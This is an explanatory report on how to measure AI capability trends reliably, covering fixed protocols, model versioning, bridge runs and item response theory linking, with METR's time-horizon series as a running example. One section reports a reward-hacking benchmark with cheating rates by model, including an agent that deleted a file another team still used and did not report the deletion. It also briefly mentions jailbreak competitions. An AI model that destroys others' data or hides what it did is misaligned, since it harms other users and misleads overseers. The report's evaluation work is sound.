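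In the pseudonymous post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes what some of those scores measure. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price. By 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than that price, and none had beaten it after Dominus allowed for the 527 simultaneous tests. The AI system Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest, so their similar scores on these questions could partly reflect how good the market price already was. This objection applies to only part of ForecastBench and doesn't explain the bots' improvement in the Metaculus tournaments.

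### A ranking without a trend

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with results on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that makes a task look complete instead of doing it properly. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

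The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results support only a rough ranking. The confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each scenario accounts for 4 percentage points of the total, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

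In these first results, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%. Both took the same test, so this is good evidence that the newer model cheats less on these tasks. But one pair of models doesn't show that agents in general are becoming more honest, or how quickly. Google's results are even weaker evidence of a trend. Its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash models are smaller and cheaper, so the difference may not be due to the new generation.

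Gray Swan runs each new release on its benchmarks and keeps the items private to limit contamination. Over time, the results should show whether new models cheat less than today's.

The company also holds public competitions in which people try to get round models' safeguards. It has run 19 since September 2024, but their results don't necessarily show a trend. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. A lower rate next time could mean stronger safeguards, less skilled attackers or different models.

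### An index that outsiders cannot rerun

Google DeepMind tracks its own models with an internal capability index. In October 2026 the company reported that the index had risen at a steady rate and that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

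One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment. Without the earlier scores, nobody could have known that Argon's was unusually high. But one high score could be a single jump or the start of faster progress, and it will take scores from later models to tell which.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with Morris (2026), in *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves*. *The News International* reported that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts may be right, since AI could be doing more of the work while further progress becomes harder, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Or the situation may have changed between the two statements.

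Outsiders can't use the index to decide between these explanations, because they can't run its tests or check whether DeepMind has changed them. They can follow Gemini models on public measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but those measures don't include models that DeepMind uses only internally. If AI is speeding up DeepMind's research, the effect may appear first in those models.

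## Fixing what is tested and how

Before its first round, a programme has to define the ability it will track. It can then write the protocol and decide which parts may change between rounds.

### From an ability to a protocol

Suppose the team with the 200 software faults wants to repeat its test every year. A useful definition of what it tests would be "repairing a reported fault in an unfamiliar Python project, without human help, so that the project's tests pass". "Coding ability" would be too vague, because one round might test it with small repairs and the next with whole applications.

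The definition should also list what it leaves out, such as writing new programs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this and advises measuring the components of an ability separately. The team could give one score for whether the model finds the faulty lines and another for whether its repair works. If the total rises, the team can see which part improved.

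Much of the protocol follows from the definition. "Without human help" means that the scaffold can't ask a person for hints, and "unfamiliar" rules out famous projects that a model has probably seen in training. The team should then sort everything else into three groups:

- **Never changes during the series:** the definition and what counts as success.
- **Changes only with a bridge run:** prompts, scaffold, tools, budgets and automatic graders. Items belong here too, though replacing them also requires special methods for linking the old and new sets.
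- **Changes freely:** anything that can't affect a score, such as how the team displays the results.

The International Network suggests numbering each version of a test the way programmers number software versions, with separate digits for major redesigns, smaller additions and bug fixes. Even a bug fix can change scores, so the team should rerun the test on at least one model after every change.

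### The record of each round

Later readers can only check what the team saved. The record of a round should include:

- **Model:** the exact version requested, the version name that the service returned, the company hosting it, and the date and time of each request.
- **Prompts:** the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message.
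- **Scaffold and tools:** the exact version of the code, the tools available and whether the model could use the internet.
- **Settings:** how much reasoning the team asked for, how random the output could be, and whether the provider's safeguards were on.
- **Limits:** tokens, time and attempts allowed for each item.
- **Scoring:** the version of the scoring code or grading guide. If a language model does the grading, the record needs its version and prompt too.
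- **Raw outputs:** every answer and log, including failures and the grader's own output.

Facchini (2026) had trouble in *Auditing a Moving Target* because one of these details was missing. The study tested whether language models would invest different amounts in the same startup depending on the founder's gender, origin and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned a year later. In the first round, the software did not save the version names that the services supplied. Billing records later helped to confirm three of the models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to confirm the fourth.

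Facchini had the prompts from both rounds because the software had saved them. The two files were byte-for-byte identical, so different prompts could not explain any change in the results.

Of 248,400 answers across all rounds, 251 did not follow the required format. Discarding them would have biased the result, because one model made these errors more often for some kinds of founder than others. Facchini had kept the full text and could recover a decision from every answer.

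### Fixed protocol or best elicitation

Under a fixed protocol, every model in every round gets the same prompts, scaffold and budget. If a newer model scores higher by more than chance would explain, it must be better at the test under those conditions. A fixed protocol also takes less work, since nobody has to build a new scaffold for each round.

Over time, though, a fixed protocol comes to understate what models can do. An old scaffold may lack tools that developers now use, or stop a model before it has finished. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a small fixed budget would understate the newest models' abilities most.

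The alternative is to give each model the best elicitation available at the time. A government worried about misuse needs this result, because attackers won't limit themselves to a two-year-old scaffold. But if scores rise, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better models rather than better scaffolds.

Results also depend on how much effort staff put into testing each model. If three engineers spend a month on one model and one engineer spends a day on the next, the second may look worse for that reason alone. A programme that uses best elicitation should therefore set a limit on staff time and record the time spent.

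The remedy is to run both a fixed test and an updated one, which can be identical in the first round. In later rounds, the team tests the newest model once under the original protocol and again with the best current methods. The table gives an invented example.

| Run | Score | Gain over the row above | Source of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model, original protocol | 40% | | |
| Newer model, original protocol | 52% | 12 points | Better model |
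| Newer model, best current elicitation | 64% | 12 points | Better elicitation |
| **Total** | | **24 points** | |

How the gain divides between elicitation and the model depends on which the team changes first. If the older model scores 46% with the best current elicitation, then changing elicitation first attributes 6 points to better elicitation and 18 to the better model. The two orders give different answers because the newer model makes better use of the new scaffold. Publishing all four scores is best, but the team can only get the older model's score with current elicitation if that model is still available.

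A programme that lacks the resources to run both the fixed protocol and extra elicitation on every model could run the protocol on all of them and the extra elicitation only on the strongest. If its main purpose is to warn about dangerous abilities, it should prioritise elicitation and accept a less precise measure of the trend.

### The fall in US reading scores

US school testing provides an example of what can happen when a programme changes its protocol. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Its 1986 reading results were much lower than those from 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds, but slightly higher for 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that this was apparently the first such abnormal result in NAEP's 18-year history. Officials delayed publication while they investigated.

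Staff at the Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, were the first to investigate the anomaly. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They knew several details of the assessment had changed since 1984 but couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from their data.

The Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts, whose findings appear in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988). In 1986 pupils took the test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and answered more background questions. The gap between weak and strong readers had widened, and the panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high, because stricter graduation rules may have led more weak 17-year-olds to drop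 out of school before the test.

One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics might have harmed younger pupils who were already struggling. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a fall. He also worried that NAEP wouldn't be much use if people looked for another explanation whenever a result surprised them.

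NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to help settle the question, and found average reading scores back at their 1984 level. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that the apparent decline probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) later attributed part of it to changes in the order and context of the items, meaning where each question appeared and which questions surrounded it.

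*‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the new analysis still found slightly lower scores in 1986 at every age, and that the researchers said they did not fully understand why. NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its report on trends. Zwick and colleagues concluded from the episode, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

Most AI tests present each item in a fresh conversation, so the order of items matters less than it did for pupils. Small changes to the wording of a prompt or the required answer format are more likely to cause problems. Their effects are also much easier to check, because an AI team can run the same model on both versions of a test in the same week, whereas NAEP could not go back and give the 1984 test to the pupils of 1986.

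### One stable assessment and one that changes

NAEP settled on two parallel assessments. The long-term trend assessment keeps its questions and procedures as stable as possible, while the main assessment can change with school curricula. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, says NAEP separated them because of the 1986 problem. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, traces the parallel data collection to a 1984 redesign. By 2016 the long-term trend assessment allowed comparisons back to the early 1970s, whereas the main one went back only to 1990 in mathematics and 1992 in reading.

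The two assessments don't always agree. Kolen cites an analysis in which the main assessment showed greater relative gains in high school writing. It is hard to say why, because the assessments differ in content, mix of question types, and whether they select pupils by age or school grade. An AI programme could avoid this ambiguity by using the same items and scoring for its fixed and best-elicitation runs, so only the elicitation differs.

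A question can come to measure something different even if its wording stays the same. A NAEP science question about acid rain became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because acid rain was in the news more and not because pupils knew more science. Contamination can likewise make an unchanged item in an AI test easier without any improvement in the ability it was meant to measure.

In 2004 NAEP eventually had to update the procedures of even its stable assessment, partly to accommodate pupils with disabilities. It collected one set of data under the old procedures and another under the new ones, as in a bridge run. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP could continue the series.

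Running two assessments also costs more than running one. By December 2016, NAEP had postponed that year's long-term trend round first to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons. An AI programme that skips its fixed-protocol run may never fill the gap, because the models it missed may no longer be available.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A team can keep its test the same and still be wrong about what changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, meaning divisible only by itself and 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

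Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged that performance might have fallen on some tasks, though most of its measures had improved.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. Both versions usually skipped the divisions needed to check. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's default guess had changed, and that the original study gave no evidence that it had lost a capability.

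Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the full set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what random guessing would achieve. If its results on the primes were the same as in the original test, the March version got about 70% of the composites right and the June version got nearly all of them right because it was calling almost everything composite.

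The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's. One possible reason is that they had removed numbers with factors below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer by, for example, looking at the last digit.

The revised figures show that accuracy did fall with this prompt, but by much less than the original figures suggested. They don't show how well the June version could have done with a better prompt. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer to the original questions shrank from 821 characters to about four.

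The coding results depended on the scoring method. The share of GPT-4's answers to 50 programming problems that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge could not run it. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the score was 52% in March and 70% in June. The original fall mattered to developers whose software ran GPT-4's output directly, but anyone tracking programming ability would want the corrected score.

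Sometimes a model and its scaffold are incompatible. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score with a popular scaffold rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for a later version. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the scaffold rejected it because of its format. Reading the raw outputs is often the only way to notice such mismatches.

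### A fixed name is not a fixed system

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions of each model. An evaluator could have kept using the March version for as long as OpenAI offered it. But many services also offer an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. All nine providers in the study offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each alias currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the company's published safety tests.

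The versions behind consumer chatbots are even harder to identify. Seven of the providers ran a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which exact version was answering users. A programme that tests a chatbot through its website may therefore have to leave the version blank in its record and rely on the date.

Asking for a dated version of a model helps, but the provider can still change the safety filters, default settings or hardware. When Facchini repeated an evaluation after a year, only one of the four original models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was available under the same name and through the same service. Facchini sent it 5,400 requests in each round. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths as large, and the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly.

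Facchini can't tell what caused the change. The missing version names leave some doubt about the first round, and Facchini settled on the hypothesis after collecting both sets of data. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a dated version will behave the same a year later.

Providers sometimes replace a model and document the change, as Google did when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. A programme that saved only the model name it requested could still easily have recorded the wrong model.

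An overall score can also hide changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a pinned model version's answers in June and August. One component of its bias had halved, while a closely related one had not changed. The study recommends recording the date as well as the version name, and checking a few specific behaviours each time.

The hosting company can also affect results. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. If a programme switches hosts between rounds, it should do a bridge run on both.

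### Detecting changes that nobody announced

The cheap hourly checks of token probabilities described earlier can detect very small changes to a model. They detected none in the 19 OpenAI services they covered in 2025. But Chauvin and colleagues could get these probabilities from only 23% of the services they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model using only the text of its replies. At the least random setting, a model usually gives the same first token every time it gets the same prompt. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates unpredictably between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same one.

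The method works in three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. Send them again at regular intervals and look for a lasting change in the answers.

Checking several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new requests will all return the same token a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five less than one time in a thousand.

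Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The host's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes came from redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model. In controlled tests, their text-only method was nearly as accurate as checking probabilities. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $67 for the best earlier text-only method, which was slightly less accurate.

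The method doesn't work on every service. In a separate search of 131 services, Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78%. They also left out expensive services, so a programme that tracks the most advanced models would have to check whether the method works on those models.

If a model's weights are public, a programme can compare a provider's service with its own copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The test avoids obvious patterns in its requests, so a dishonest provider can't easily spot them and send them to the genuine model. The host Replicate makes the comparison simpler by giving each deployed model an identifier calculated from its contents. An evaluator who saves the identifier can later confirm that the model is exactly the same. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent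 at any other provider or host they examined.

Some changes are accidental, and some affect only part of the traffic. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and the problem went undetected for weeks. At its worst, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A test run during that time could have mixed normal and degraded answers, and the model's version name would not have shown this.

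A programme should run a quick check before, during and after each round. If the check finds a change partway through, the team should stop, rerun some of the items already used, and compare the new answers with the old ones. If the scores differ, the team should restart the round or report the results from before and after the change separately.

It also helps to keep one open-weight model on the programme's own machines and test it in every round with the same software and settings. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, the team should look for a fault in the test before reporting that other models have changed.

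## Replacing test questions without breaking the trend

Even a programme that never changes its protocol eventually has to replace questions that have leaked or become too easy. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends updating benchmarks continually. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score may come from the questions rather than the models.

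Suppose the team that tests software repair replaces all 200 faults in its test, and the best score falls from 80% to 65%. Most readers would guess that the new faults are harder. If the score had risen to 85% instead, they would probably have believed that models had improved, though the evidence would have been just as poor.

### Ways to renew a test

A programme can write far more items than it needs, keep them all secret and draw a new set at random for each round. These sets have the same difficulty on average, though two small ones can differ by several points by chance.

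Keeping test items secret makes it harder for outsiders to spot faulty ones. The secrecy is also never complete, because the team has to send its items to a company's servers whenever it tests a closed model. METR (2026) keeps about 85% of the tasks in its time-horizon series private. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it tests open-weight models on these tasks only through hosting companies that don't retain its data.

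Writing new questions for every round protects better against leaks, but the difficulty may change each time. Metaculus can still compare rounds of FutureEval because professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, though this works only if the professionals are about equally skilled each time. Few programmes can afford a comparison group like this.

Another way to limit contamination is to use questions published after a model's training data ends, such as those from last month's mathematics competition. Anyone can inspect the questions, and the model can't have memorised them. However, the team has to trust the company's stated training cutoff and block any internet access that would let the model look up the answers. The protection also expires as new models are released, since a question published in March is new to a model trained on data up to January but may not be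 new to its successor trained on data up to June.

LiveBench, a public benchmark launched in 2024, takes many of its questions from recent competitions, research papers and news articles, and its maintainers replace questions in dated releases. Readers can compare models within one release, but scores from different releases aren't directly comparable because the questions differ and may be harder. Comparing them would first require linking the releases, for example through models tested on both.

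Linking is the calculation that puts scores from different versions of a test on one scale. The versions must have either items or models in common.

Anchor items are test questions that the team keeps unchanged from one round to the next. If a new model beats an old one on the anchors, the team can estimate how much better the new model is, and then work out whether the new items are harder than those they replaced. The main advantage is that the team needs only the old model's saved answers, so the method works even if the company has withdrawn that model. The main risk is that anchors stay in use longest, so they have the most time to leak.

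A bridge run links old and new test items by running the same model on both. Running an old model on the new items is usually safer than running a new model on the old ones, because the old model's training ended before anyone wrote the new items, while the new model may have seen the old ones. But the old model must still be available, and it must get some of the new items right, because a score of zero would show only that they are too hard for it.

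A programme can combine these methods. It could draw most of its items from a secret pool, keep a fifth of them as anchors, and run two or three older models on each new version.

### Calculating the link

School testing bodies have long used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together. The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

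P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. To work backwards from a score *p*, the team calculates the difference between ability and difficulty as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This formula depends only on differences, so the team can choose where to put zero. Suppose it sets the difficulty of Form 1, the first version of its test, at 0. To keep the example simple, all items within a form are equally hard.

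1. Old model A scores 60% on Form 1. Since ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, its ability is 0.41.
2. A year later the team writes Form 2 and gives it to A in a bridge run. A scores 40%, so its ability is 0.41 below the difficulty of the items. Form 2 therefore has a difficulty of 0.81, allowing for rounding.
3. New model B scores 60% on Form 2. Its ability is 0.41 above 0.81, or 1.22.
4. A model with an ability of 1.22 would score 77% on Form 1.

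| Model | Ability | Form 1 (difficulty 0) | Form 2 (difficulty 0.81) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.41 | 60% | 40% (bridge run) |
| B | 1.22 | 77% (calculated) | 60% |

Without the bridge run, readers would see 60% in both years and conclude that nothing had changed, even though the score on Form 1 rose by 17 points.

The gap between A and B is 20 points on Form 2, although the difference in ability is the same. A given improvement in ability adds fewer points when a model is already near the top of a test.

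The team can see that B beats A without the formula, because both models took Form 2. It needs the link to compare B with models that took only Form 1 and are no longer available. Items in a real test vary in difficulty, so the team estimates the difficulty of each one separately, but the principle is the same.

### How a link goes wrong

Linking error is the error in the estimated difference in difficulty between two versions of a test. In the example, the estimate of 0.81 comes from only two scores from one model. If each form has 100 items and the answers are independent, the standard error is about 0.29. A 95% confidence interval for Form 2's difficulty would then run from about 0.25 to 1.38, and B's equivalent score on Form 1 could be anywhere from 66% to 86%, even before counting the uncertainty in B's own score.

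Testing more new models on Form 2 doesn't solve this problem, because the team converts all their scores with the same link. If the link makes scores too high, every model in the round will look better than it is. The team needs more items or more bridge models.

Linking errors also build up. If a programme writes a new form every year and each link has a standard error of 0.29, the standard error between the first form and the sixth will be about 0.65. The team can limit this by occasionally linking a new form directly to a much older one.

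Anchor items have the same problem when there are too few. With 20 anchors, one extra correct answer raises a score from 60% to 65% and the estimated ability by 0.21, a quarter of the gain from A to B.

Leaked anchors are worse because they push the trend in one direction. Suppose A scores 60% on 20 anchors of difficulty 0, and five of them then leak into the training data of a new model that is no more capable than A. The new model gets all five right and 60% of the other 15, so it scores 70% on the anchors. The team concludes that the new model's ability is 0.85, up from A's 0.41.

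The new model also scores 60% on the rest of the new form, which is actually as hard as the old one. The team now thinks the model is stronger than that score suggests, so it concludes that the new items are 0.44 harder. It then adds 0.44 to the estimated ability of every model that takes those items, including models that never saw the leaked anchors.

The team can look for this by checking whether any anchor has become much easier compared with the others, as NAEP's question about acid rain did. If all the anchors have leaked, the comparison won't work, and it is better to use a bridge model that finished training before the leak, because its answers will give an uncontaminated estimate of how hard the new items are.

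### Models disagree about which items are hard

The Rasch model assumes that if one question is harder than another, it is harder for every AI model. This assumption is often false, as AISI saw when newer models did worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

Differences between companies can be just as large. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a similar formula to predict scores on whole benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

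A link can therefore depend on which model the team uses for the bridge run. Suppose a model from another company also scored 60% on Form 1 but scored 50% on Form 2, compared with A's 40%. Using that model alone, the team would estimate Form 2's difficulty at 0.41 and B's equivalent score on Form 1 at 69%, reducing the gain from 17 points to 9.

This is a serious objection to any link based on one model, but not to linking in general. Comparing raw scores requires an even stronger assumption, that the two forms are equally hard for every model. The team can also use bridge models from several companies and publish the link from each. If the links are similar, the objection matters little for that test. If they differ widely, the test probably mixes several abilities, and the team should put each ability on its own scale.

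More flexible statistics can also help. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that a model's ability and a task's difficulty did not fully account for how the model did on the task. Their formula therefore lets the chance of success vary around the predicted value, and treats repeated attempts by one model at one task as related. Counting eight such failures as eight independent pieces of evidence would make the results seem more certain than they are.

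### Joining benchmarks after the fact

The methods so far require planning, but Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmarks that different teams designed separately. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their formula resembles the Rasch model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

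The slope accounts for some benchmarks having a wider range of difficulty than others. If all the tasks are about equally hard, scores rise sharply once models reach that level, whereas they rise gradually if the tasks range from trivial to very hard.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Each remaining model linked the benchmarks it had taken, so two models could be compared even if they shared none. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

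The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On WinoGrande, the formula gives them scores of 83% and 93%, a gap of only 10 points. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, where GPT-5 would score 50%, GPT-4 would score 26%, a gap of 24 points. Because the index can combine results from easier and harder tests, it can track progress for longer than any single test. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

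Combining benchmarks afterwards can't correct for differences in how people ran them. Epoch AI produced some of the scores with consistent methods but collected others from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

The calculation estimates every capability and difficulty together, so new results can change an old model's figure. Anyone who cites the index should therefore give the date. The published version also uses different units from the paper, so figures from the two aren't directly comparable.

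A model's score on the index doesn't show what it can do at work. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### METR's revised task suite

METR's series uses units that people can understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours may finish such a task much faster than that. The formula is:

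P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log human time)))

METR's method is close to the Rasch model, with human time as the measure of difficulty. In principle, METR can add new tasks without anchor items or bridge runs, because the time people take already gives each task's difficulty. But this works only if tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for AI. METR reports that among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The choice of tasks can therefore affect the result a lot.

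*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

METR retested only 14 of its 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some would have needed large changes to the scaffold or had never been among the strongest. The estimates moved in opposite directions for older and newer models:

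| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Progress looked faster because the estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR still used its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in that calculation.

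METR had also moved its tests to different software, so it checked whether that had caused the changes in its results. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but the other three showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that the changes came mainly from the tasks and from random variation between runs. It had also tested two models on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn.

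METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. A programme can avoid some of this shift by writing down the mix it wants, such as the number of items of each length and subject, and following it whenever it replaces items.

Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest another reason why GPT-4's estimates fell so far. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so in that range a small change in a model's success rate can greatly change its horizon. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

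### Where METR's series stands now

Even the larger suite soon became too easy, and METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in a February 2026 progress report. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) was 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it had become very hard to tell models apart at that level.

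When few tasks are hard enough, a handful can decide the result. In March 2026, METR recalculated models' time horizons without its public tasks. Most changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. The drop came almost entirely from a few tasks about optimising code and models, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspected that the drop mainly reflected how few tasks there were. Contamination would also fit the pattern, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks.

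Calculation errors also matter more near the top of a test. The same month, METR corrected an error that had raised the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so the January figures in the table are slightly out of date.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next major update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

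Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than January's 131 days, but the task suite has changed again, which may account for some of the difference.

The rate of growth is still more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are too long by the same proportion, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. Changing the tasks is a greater risk to the trend because it can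 affect weak and strong models differently, as it did in January.

A second series can help check a trend. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. LiveBench and SWE-bench Verified both predicted these values less accurately than guessing the average would have. Replacing questions can't be the only reason, because SWE-bench Verified uses a fixed set.

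### When to retire a test

METR's suite was nearly saturated in February, and the major update came out in November. A programme that waits until its test is too easy before updating it may spend most of a year unable to distinguish between the strongest models.

The Rasch model can help the team plan when to start building a replacement form. If the best models keep improving as fast as they did from A to B, a form on which the best model scores 60% will reach 77% after one more round, 88% after two and 94% after three. The improvement in the third round is as large as in the first but adds only 6 points, so it is easy to miss. If a replacement takes a year to build and rounds are annual, the team should start when the best model scores about 60–70%.

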